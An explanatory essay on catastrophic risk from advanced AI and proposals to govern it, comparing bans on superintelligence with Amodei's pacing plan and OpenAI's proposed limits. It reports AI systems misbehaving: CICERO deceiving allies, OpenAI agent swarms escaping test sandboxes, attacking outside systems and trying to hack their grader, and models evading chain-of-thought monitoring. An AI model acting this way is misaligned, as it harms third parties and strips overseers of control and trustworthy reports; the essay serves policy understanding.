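# Catastrophic risk from advanced AI and humanity's collective responsibility to govern it

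## What the question is and why it became urgent

Catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that it will cause harm on the scale of a whole society or larger, such as mass death or the permanent loss of human control. Many people who take this risk seriously also value what AI already does, and expect its harms to outweigh its benefits only beyond some level of capability. If they are right, somebody has to decide where to stop or slow down, and the decision will only work if the companies and countries building AI follow it.

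### The main terms

Existential risk is a narrower idea than catastrophic risk. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses the term for catastrophes from which humanity could not recover. It includes both extinction and a permanent dystopia, in which people survive with no prospect of a better future. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors could rebuild. The difference matters because someone may accept a small chance of a recoverable disaster in return for large benefits, but refuse the same chance of an unrecoverable one.

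Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. US government documents may now use the term for an ordinary chatbot, because in September 2026 President Trump ordered the federal government to write "Super Intelligence" wherever it had written "AI" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The danger point is the level of AI capability beyond which further advances do more harm than good. Nobody has located it, and it may move. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, a frontier developer, meaning one of the companies building the most capable models of their time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong, so its probability is not fixed. If he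 is right, developers can raise the danger point through good safeguards or lower it through carelessness.

Recursive self-improvement means AI does a growing share of the work of building better AI, so progress speeds up. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Martin describes models that build their own successors without relying on human adjustments. He adds that once models are more capable than the people who train them, people have by definition lost the power to impose their will. That conclusion is hasty, since managers routinely direct specialists who know more than they do. The worry about speed is harder to dismiss, because people need time to check a new model, and each generation would leave them less of it.

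### Four sources of catastrophe

Hendrycks and his co-authors at the non-profit Center for AI Safety trace catastrophic risk to malicious use, AI races, organisational accidents and rogue AI.

Malicious use is when people deliberately use AI to cause harm. In 2022, researchers changed a drug-design system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Hendrycks and colleagues write that within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including the nerve agent VX and some new molecules that may be deadlier. Making a weapon from one of these designs still takes materials and laboratory skill. According to Martin, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that users in several unnamed countries had tried to use its model Claude for research that could help build biological weapons.

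A race between AI developers can cause disaster even if nobody intends harm, because competitors release systems before they are ready. When Microsoft launched an AI search engine in February 2023, its chief executive announced that a race had begun. A Microsoft technology executive wrote internally that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about problems the company could fix later. Within weeks, the chatbot had threatened users. Nobody was harmed, but releasing a more powerful system with the same haste could be disastrous.

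Organisations also have accidents when they are under no great pressure, as the nuclear industry did at Chernobyl. The Center for AI Safety gives a small example from OpenAI, whose researchers once accidentally made a language model produce the worst output it could because of a bug in the reward function, the formula that scores a model's output during training. The fault was harmless in a text generator but would be harmful in a system that runs a power grid.

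A rogue AI pursues goals that its developers did not intend and evades their attempts to correct it. Meta trained a system called CICERO to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances, and trained it to be honest, but it made false promises to its allies and then betrayed them. Diplomacy rewards betrayal, so this is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere, and for some years most of the examples were of this kind. Stronger evidence came in summer 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that take actions on their own) broke out of a test environment and attacked outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

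### Why one developer's caution does not settle the matter

A company that builds a more capable model collects much of the gain in revenue and share value, but if the model causes a catastrophe, nearly all of the loss falls on other people. According to Basu, who reported on a leaked copy, Anthropic's share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Unlike the people who bought shares, the rest of the public bears that risk without having agreed to it or standing to profit from it.

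Suppose, using invented figures, that the next step in capability would earn a company $100 billion but carries a one in a thousand chance of a disaster costing the world $500 trillion. The expected harm is $500 billion. The company cannot lose more than it is worth, say $1.5 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $1.5 billion and the step looks well worth taking. The step is bad for the world unless the public's share of the benefits is worth more than $400 billion. That share could be large. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and a developer's profits would leave out most of the value of a cure, just as they leave out most of the harm. The company's profit is therefore a poor guide to the right decision, but this doesn't mean that the right decision is always to stop.

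Caution by most developers is not enough either. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine several research teams, each deciding whether to publish an AI system that would speed up biology research but might also help someone make a weapon. A single team that thinks the benefits outweigh the danger can publish, even if all the others decide not to. If ten teams judge independently and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does so is about 65 per cent.

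Rivalry puts a developer at a disadvantage if it holds back, even when it wants to. This is a collective action problem, in which each party gains by acting alone although all would be better off acting together. In the table below, two developers each choose whether to slow down or continue. The numbers rank each developer's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with developer A's number first.

| | B slows down | B continues |
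|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 (safer progress, and neither falls behind) | 1, 4 (A loses customers and investors to B) |
| **A continues** | 4, 1 (B loses customers and investors to A) | 2, 2 (the race goes on at full risk) |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by slowing down. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and 1 by slowing down. A therefore does better by continuing in either case, and so does B. Both continue and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both slowed down. An unenforced promise to slow down doesn't change these payoffs. Under an enforceable rule whose penalty for continuing is larger than the gain, each developer does better by slowing down, whatever the other does.

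Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma. Martin thinks the leading developers see themselves as caught in one, each unwilling to slow down without some assurance that its rivals will not exploit the delay. The same logic applies between states, where the stakes are higher. Hendrycks and colleagues use hypothetical percentages to illustrate this, describing military leaders who accept a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superhuman weapons because they see a 99 per cent chance of losing a war without them.

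The table rests on the assumption that a developer's best outcome is to continue while the other slows down. A developer convinced that its next model could kill everyone would instead prefer that both slow down, and would need only confidence that the other side will do so. How hard it is to reach an agreement therefore depends partly on how dangerous the rivals believe the technology is.

### From early warnings to the autumn of 2026

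People worried about advanced AI long before the technology existed. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine clever enough to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". He thought people would benefit only if the machine were docile enough to tell them how to control it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide readership, and by 2016 researchers inside the industry, including Amodei, were working on the technical side of the problem.

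The first prominent call for collective restraint came in March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If they did not do so quickly, it asked governments to impose a moratorium. The laboratories did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, launched a new AI company, xAI, that summer, which is roughly what one would expect from the table.

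Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones of the time. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This argument is persuasive for laboratory research but less so for laws, inspection methods and treaties, which take years to prepare and could have benefited from the extra time. In October 2025 the same institute published another statement, this time calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support for building it.

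Public attention rose sharply in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI had already paused its most advanced training in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment in which developers test a system (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). The surge in attention began, according to *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), when the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on 9 September that he was resigning from Anthropic over the danger of human extinction. Others had left AI companies with similar warnings, but this time important staff who remained at the company publicly endorsed the warning (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026). Three days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI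 quickly agreed. On 20 September another OpenAI model escaped from a restricted training environment, and the company paused training again (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). Six companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House on 29 September, and within two weeks campaigners had launched Team Human, a movement for an international agreement to slow AI down (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). On 18 November the signatories of a statement led by the Center for AI Safety accused Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. Anthropic went public the next day, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, 2026). At the start of December, Amodei's proposals for legislation were still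 what he called an early outline.

A change in the technology lies behind these events. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now does more of the work of building the next generation. In November he added that it was surpassing human abilities in one domain after another. He fears that within six to twelve months of September a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. He has a commercial interest in persuading people that his products are powerful, but he also sees evidence that outsiders do not, and he is not alone. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that experts think superintelligence could arrive as early as 2027. Such a forecast may well be wrong, but if it is right, there is less time to prepare.

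### Four answers

Supporters of prohibition want governments to ban the building of superintelligence, either permanently or until developers meet stated conditions. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now rather than wait for another warning shot. Supporters of pacing, including Amodei, would let capability grow under shared limits, slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Others would leave the speed of development largely alone and rely on institutions to adapt and build resilience, a society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm after a technology has spread. Opponents of collective limits see the limits as the greater danger. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, quoted in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), objected that Amodei's plan would stop open-source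 AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

These positions differ in how much they trust human institutions as well as in how much they fear the technology. The people most alarmed by AI also rely heavily on the state, because a ban works only if governments can find a secret project and shut it down. Someone who worries little about AI may oppose limits mainly because they distrust whoever would enforce them.

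The positions differ on whether a danger point exists and whether anyone would recognise it before passing it. They differ on how well institutions have governed dangerous technologies in the past, and on whether rivals, especially China and the United States, would keep an agreement that each has reason to break. They also differ on who is responsible for the risk and who may decide how much of it everyone else must bear. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes Amodei's warning about commercial races but does not want him setting the pace, because he runs the company that is winning.

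## The case for prohibiting superintelligence

Many supporters of a ban expect superintelligence to end in catastrophe, but their best argument does not need that forecast. It has three premises:

1. Nobody can show that a superintelligence would stay under human control.
2. If people lost control of one, they could not regain it, and they might not survive.
3. No company or government may impose a risk of this kind on everyone else without first showing that the danger is acceptably small.

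If all three are true, nobody should build a superintelligence yet. Several companies are trying to build one anyway, so governments have to stop them.

### Which premise carries the weight

The evidence for the first premise begins with how developers make AI. They use an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can read the model's goals from those numbers. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, cites Amodei's estimate that people understand perhaps 3 per cent of what happens inside AI models. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that control becomes harder as the gap in ability grows. A chief executive, for example, could not keep up with staff who worked a hundred times faster. A superintelligence would also reason in ways its supervisors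 could not follow, and Aguirre compares the person giving it orders to a fern in charge of General Motors.

Aguirre overstates the point by writing that this "approaches a mathematical fact", and admits in a footnote that the formal results are less thorough than pure mathematics would require. The premise requires only the weaker claim that nobody has yet shown how to keep control, and the leading developers treat the problem as unsolved.

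AI companies' main plan for alignment, the work of making an AI system's goals match what people want, is to have each generation of AI help align the next. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) accept that this might work if companies were far more cautious than they are. But they worry that AI systems may become too dangerous to trust before they are capable enough to solve alignment.

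Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a Stanford course on AI's social and economic impact, replied to Miotti in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. Kaplan argues that computers have no goals beyond the ones people give them. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, OpenAI had switched off the model's safeguards and told it to pursue advanced attacks. Afterwards the model finished its task and reported the results, which is good evidence that it had no goal of getting free. But nobody at OpenAI wanted it to attack another company, so even on Kaplan's account a system can escape control while pursuing a goal that people gave it.

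That escape was reversible because Hugging Face detected the intrusion and both companies repaired the flaws. The second premise therefore depends on a superintelligence being far better than today's models at resisting correction. Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive mass unemployment, cyberattacks and even AI-assisted biological weapons, and they reserve the word "irreversible" for systems that could disempower people permanently. The distinction matters because societies usually learn to manage a technology from its failures, after which courts make the company pay and regulators tighten the rules, and neither can happen after human extinction.

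The argument depends most on the third premise, which makes uncertainty a reason to stop. When a system's safety is uncertain, builders must wait if they have to show that it is safe, but they can go ahead if critics have to show that it is dangerous. Amodei takes the first two premises seriously but still wants companies to continue at a slower pace, so his disagreement with Miotti is largely about the third.

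Aguirre points out that governments already put the burden of proof on the makers of aircraft and medicines. But drug regulators let a company make and test a medicine before they decide, and they weigh its benefits against its risks. Supporters of prohibition want a decision before anyone builds a superintelligent system. They fear that testing the system could cause an accident, and that a company that has spent billions on it will find a reason to use it.

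### The October 2025 statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the shortest proposal, calls for a ban on building superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the project. One signatory wrote in Asia Times that this was a call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause that campaigners had sought in 2023. A pause ends on a set date, even if no one has worked out how to develop superintelligence safely.

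More than 71,000 people have signed the statement. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. Miotti adds Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump; Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser; and Admiral Mike Mullen, once the highest-ranking US military officer. These people agree on little else and may want a ban for different reasons. The statement's introduction lists several, from economic obsolescence to extinction. The signatories left open how anyone would recognise superintelligence in advance and who would judge whether scientists agree.

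### What Aguirre would close off and what would remain

Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants to stop developers well before they reach superintelligence, by keeping them from building artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the best humans.

Governments would enforce the outer limit by capping compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. Aguirre proposes a cap of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations on the total compute used to produce any model's output, more than any developer had used when he wrote. A second cap, of 10²⁰ operations per second, would keep a system from running too fast for people to supervise. That is very roughly the combined speed of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a standard AI processor.

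Below these caps, the law would put the burden of proof on developers. Anyone who built a system with all three properties would have to pay for the harm it caused, even without proof of negligence, and executives could face criminal charges. A developer could escape this liability with a safety case, a documented argument that the system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. For the most capable systems, a regulator would demand numerical guarantees of safety before development began.

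That leaves "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three properties. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a system that answers difficult questions without acting on them is general but passive. Some of these tools need little compute. According to Aguirre, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about one hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4. He concedes that the boundary is easy to cross, since someone could turn a very capable general system into an autonomous one.

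Kaplan objects that a ban would give up great benefits. More than a million people die on the roads every year, and he expects self-driving vehicles to prevent most of those deaths. He also hopes that AI will design a vaccine against all dangerous viruses. But Aguirre would keep self-driving cars, and Scher and colleagues would explicitly permit both self-driving cars and drug discovery. Kaplan reports that researchers across Stanford say AI is revolutionising their fields, but adds that they are using present systems, not superintelligence. Most of his evidence is therefore about the benefits of AI that these proposals would allow.

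The political scientist Francis Fukuyama has given another reason to think the loss would be modest. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, he argued in an October 2025 essay that economic growth is held back by the difficulty of building things in the real world and getting institutions to cooperate, not by a shortage of intelligence. This argument could also weaken the case for a ban, because the same obstacles might limit the harm a superintelligence could do.

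Aguirre admits that cures would take longer, but argues that if humanity waits until superintelligence is safe, almost everyone will still enjoy its benefits. The exceptions are people who die in the meantime. About 60 million people die each year, so a delay of decades would be a grave loss even if superintelligence could have saved only a small proportion of them. Whether the delay is justified depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much sooner superintelligence would deliver the cures than ordinary tools would.

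### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for many years. Their draft treaty has fifteen articles. The United States and China would join first and form its governing council, and other states would join later.

The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, while smaller ones would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ would prevent anyone from substantially retraining an existing model. The main limit is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's, and developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

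Anyone whose chips are together more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move them to a declared and monitored site. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares 16 H100s to the computing cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The chip limit reinforces the limits on training, because 16 H100s running at full speed would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

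That calculation holds only while training methods stay the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 4 × 10²², and the same 16 chips could train it in about four weeks. The draft therefore also prohibits research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and restricts the design of better AI chips. Its drafters call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", but they fear that without these restrictions, home computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous and inspectors would have no acceptable way to monitor them.

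A state that broke the treaty could face closer monitoring, the loss of its chips and economic sanctions. If these failed, other members could sabotage its projects with cyberattacks or destroy its data centres by force. They could do the same to a state that had never signed. Scher and colleagues describe force as a last resort and point to precedents such as the air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The threat of force might deter a reckless government, but the third premise applies to the enforcers too, because bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would impose a risk of catastrophe on people who had never agreed to it.

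One assumption in the draft treaty is now out of date. The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem capable of helping much to create superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warned that once a model could automate a substantial part of AI development, governments would also have to control how people used it, which would be more intrusive. Amodei reports that AI now does a growing share of that work, so a treaty signed today would probably have to go further than theirs.

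### Miotti's treaty and the problem of the line

Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argues for a ban on national security grounds. Military planning assumes that people control the most dangerous weapons, but a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives. No government would gain from a system that could overpower its armed forces, so Miotti thinks rival states share an interest in preventing one. A former British defence secretary, who in office regarded nuclear war as the greatest threat to humanity, also calls for a ban in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the defence think tank RUSI.

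Under Miotti's plan, the United States would ban superintelligence at home and then negotiate an international agreement, whose members would deter outsiders with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. Unlike the MIRI draft, the plan does not mention military strikes. Miotti is encouraged that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but the parallel is weak because several countries acquired nuclear weapons in that time, and a single superintelligence could be enough for disaster.

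The 2026 article contains no numerical limit, although Miotti had co-written *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Kaplan uses this omission to argue that no test separates present AI from superintelligence, or harmless research from research that leads towards it. He says a government that took the ban seriously would have to stop all of the research and withdraw the leading models from sale.

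*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Sanders and Casar before the US Congress, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A court could find that models already on sale meet that definition, and the penalties include up to 20 years in prison. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support a similar ban, but the government replied that it was not the right approach.

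Aguirre and the MIRI researchers have a better answer than the bill does. They set the limit well short of superintelligence, at an amount of compute that inspectors can count. A treaty limit can be useful without marking a natural boundary. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons, although a test of 151 kilotons would have been hardly more dangerous. However, a compute limit would stop some harmless projects and could miss a dangerous one that used little compute. Kaplan is also partly right about research, because the MIRI draft would stop much of it, though it would let people keep using existing models.

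### What would lift a ban

The proposals differ most in how they would end.

| Proposal | What would lift the ban | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute statement | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, with strong public support | Not stated |
| Aguirre | For AGI, a developer's guarantees of safety and control; for superintelligence, enough scientific understanding and capacity to govern it | Regulators for AGI; humanity as a whole for superintelligence |
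| Scher and colleagues | Possible conditions include years of success on alignment problems, agreement that the methods work, controls on misuse and a monitored global project | The governing council, unanimously |
| Miotti | Not stated | Not stated |
| Sanders and Casar | Nothing, since the ban is permanent, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* | Congress, by repealing the law |

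If "proven safe" means mathematical proof, developers could probably never meet the condition. Aguirre hopes developers will be able to prove, for example, that a person can always shut a system down. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs. But a proof covers only what developers have managed to express in mathematics. They might prove that the off switch works but overlook the possibility that the system persuades its operator not to use it.

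Engineers in other fields usually accept an estimated failure rate if they have good reason to believe it. For aircraft, that reason comes from millions of flights, a few of which end in crashes. Nobody could compile such a record for superintelligence, because the ban forbids building it and humanity might not recover from the first serious failure. The evidence would have to come from weaker systems, but supporters of prohibition doubt that success with weak systems carries over to strong ones. If no result from a permitted system could change their minds, the ban would be permanent in practice, even though it is meant to be conditional.

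Scientific consensus is an easier standard, because scientists often agree without proof. They might do so here if they understood a safety method well enough to predict when it would fail, and those predictions held for successive models. The track record that Scher and colleagues suggest would be evidence of this kind. Under their treaty, however, researchers could study existing models but would need special permission to train stronger ones. Governments would have to let someone build more capable systems to find out whether the ban could end. Doing so gradually and under supervision would be close to what advocates of pacing propose.

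## The case for continuing at a controlled pace under shared limits

Dario Amodei has set out the fullest case for pacing. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he compares humanity's position to a dangerous passage from youth to adulthood. He doubted that social and political systems were mature enough for the power AI would bring, but he believed people could come through if they faced the risks and planned for them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

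By June, Amodei was worried that AI was advancing faster than political institutions could respond. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared those institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree while an army cuts down his forest. Four years earlier, AI models could hardly program at all, and by June they were writing most of the leading AI companies' code. People can respond to this gap by speeding up the institutions or slowing down the technology. In June Amodei wanted to speed up the institutions. For example, he suggested that the US drug regulator should approve AI-discovered medicines faster, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September he also asked developers to slow down.

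### How far care can reduce the risk

Continuing at a controlled pace makes sense only if developers can change the odds of disaster, as Amodei argues they can. Two companies could train equally capable models that pose very different dangers if only one company had tested its safeguards against weapons research. Amodei thinks people can make the risks very small with the right choices. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

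Care plausibly reduces the risk, but it is hard to say by how much. If, to use invented figures, careful work cut the chance of catastrophe from 20 per cent to 10 per cent, it would be well worth doing, but the remaining risk would still be far too high. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful building will be enough. One reason to doubt that it will comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), who writes in *An Alien Mind* that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model will apply its training to new situations, so their large training runs are experiments, and the results sometimes surprise them.

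Pachocki still favours combining continued research with a coordinated slowdown, partly because safety methods have tended to arrive with more capable models. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. This method was key to making early AI assistants. If new safety methods keep coming from work on stronger models, a ban on that work would make them harder to find.

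Pachocki also thinks people will need powerful, trustworthy AI for defence. Models are becoming better than humans at breaking into computer systems, and defenders have only a short time to secure critical systems with the best models available. He calls this the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. But the argument holds only if other people are building dangerous models too. If an enforceable agreement stopped everyone from building them, defenders would have less need for stronger AI, though they would still have to defend against existing models.

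Anthropic justifies building frontier models by what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". When people choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to let the companies they turned down know why, and he reports that those companies soon take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve their safety, which does more harm than good if even the best company's safety work is inadequate. The recruiting effect is also likely to be weakest for the measures that would most hurt a rival's business, such as delaying a model for a year, which would lose it customers in a way that hiring more safety researchers would not.

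### Why Amodei now wants time

In September Amodei gave two reasons for changing course: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He was struck by how the agents behaved as a group. They attacked targets that nobody had assigned and that were unrelated to their task. Some sacrificed themselves so others could succeed, and the group tried to hack the system grading it. The damage was small, but he believes a more capable group that was no better aligned could have caused a catastrophe. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

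Pachocki also notes that the agents never tried to trick people into giving them access during the attack. They kept to that limit, which OpenAI had taught them, but broke others that the same training should have covered. This suggests that the training had some effect but did not carry over reliably to an unfamiliar situation, which is a problem researchers can study.

Amodei's argument about timing depends on that possibility. He dismisses the pause proposed in 2023 because the models of the day were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. Today's models can act as agents and deceive people, and he considers them an almost endless source of insight into what goes wrong. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the danger if slowing down gave them an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability.

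One use of that time would be to replace chain-of-thought monitoring, a safety method in which people or software read the words a reasoning model uses to work through a problem before it answers. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish those words during training, so the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan from whoever is reading. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without putting their reasoning into words. He concluded on 6 September, six days before Amodei's essay, that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

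### From embedded evaluators to an agreement

*We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes three steps, and Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone else. In that step, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with roughly the access of an employee. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei suggests METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, for the role, and compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

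This matters because outsiders who see only the finished model cannot tell whether a company rushed its training or used it internally for months before release. Bank supervisors work for public authorities that can punish a bank, while evaluators in a voluntary scheme can only report what they find. By late November, evaluators had started work at Anthropic, and the White House accord had recommended that the other signatories take similar steps.

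The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. They may need the government's help to do this legally, because antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors to restrict what they produce. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that it might prevent even a coordinated pause for safety. The third step is for the United States and other democracies to seek an understanding with authoritarian governments, above all China's, as far as they can verify it.

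### The five principles for a law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* turns from what companies might agree to what governments should require. Amodei proposes five elements for a US law:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models.
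3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A new model would have to wait before it could help build more capable ones.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Developers would not be free to raise capability faster than safety and security improved.

The government could block a model's release if the risk to the public was unacceptable, and could also block its training and use inside the company. Power over internal use matters because a model can help build its successor without ever going on sale. Amodei wants a defined procedure for these decisions, to prevent arbitrary or secret ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the power to block models but doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is immature.

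Amodei would let states pass stricter laws, and would hold a company liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, even if it followed the federal rules. He argues that liability alone is not enough, and the limit on what a company can lose in a disaster supports this.

### What a waiting period would achieve

The speed limit is the most original part of the plan. Amodei suggests waiting 60 to 90 days before anyone uses a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, and that successor builds the next, without people intervening or understanding the result. He does not object to using models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, which AI companies have done for years.

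A wait limits how often the cycle can repeat. If a model could build a better successor in one day, a company with no limit could in principle go through hundreds of generations in a year. With a wait of 60 to 90 days between generations, it would go through four to six, and people would have at least two months to examine each one. The weak point is the phrase "significantly greater", because a company might avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps.

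Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, assumes that the rule closes this loophole and takes effect in January 2027. Under those assumptions, his group's model projects that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates from a wide range. If they are roughly right, the wait would provide less than six months of the one or two extra years Amodei hopes for. The other rules, or a longer wait, would have to provide the rest.

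Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, as an experiment. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

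Lifland's group projects that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. It projects that the six-week delay in pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks the actual delay would be slightly longer. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers would keep improving their methods in the meantime, and the later training run would benefit from those improvements. The pretraining delay could still be worthwhile for its effect on security, which the projections don't measure.

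Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about how long the safety work will take. He expects that it will take many years of slower progress before anyone can align a superintelligence with high confidence. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the United States probably needs an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an agreement. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as competition with China allowed. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits.

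Nobody knows how hard alignment will be, so nobody can forecast how long it will take. A rule that allows the next step in AI development after a specified achievement, rather than after a set number of days, would remove the need to guess.

### OpenAI's moving limits

On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) proposed a rule of this kind in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Frontier developers would agree on a first limit and on what they had to achieve before crossing it, such as finding a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. They would set the limit using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, together with other measurements. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that different companies' scores are hard to compare. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to get the process started, even though they gave competitors a clearer view of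 the company's progress.

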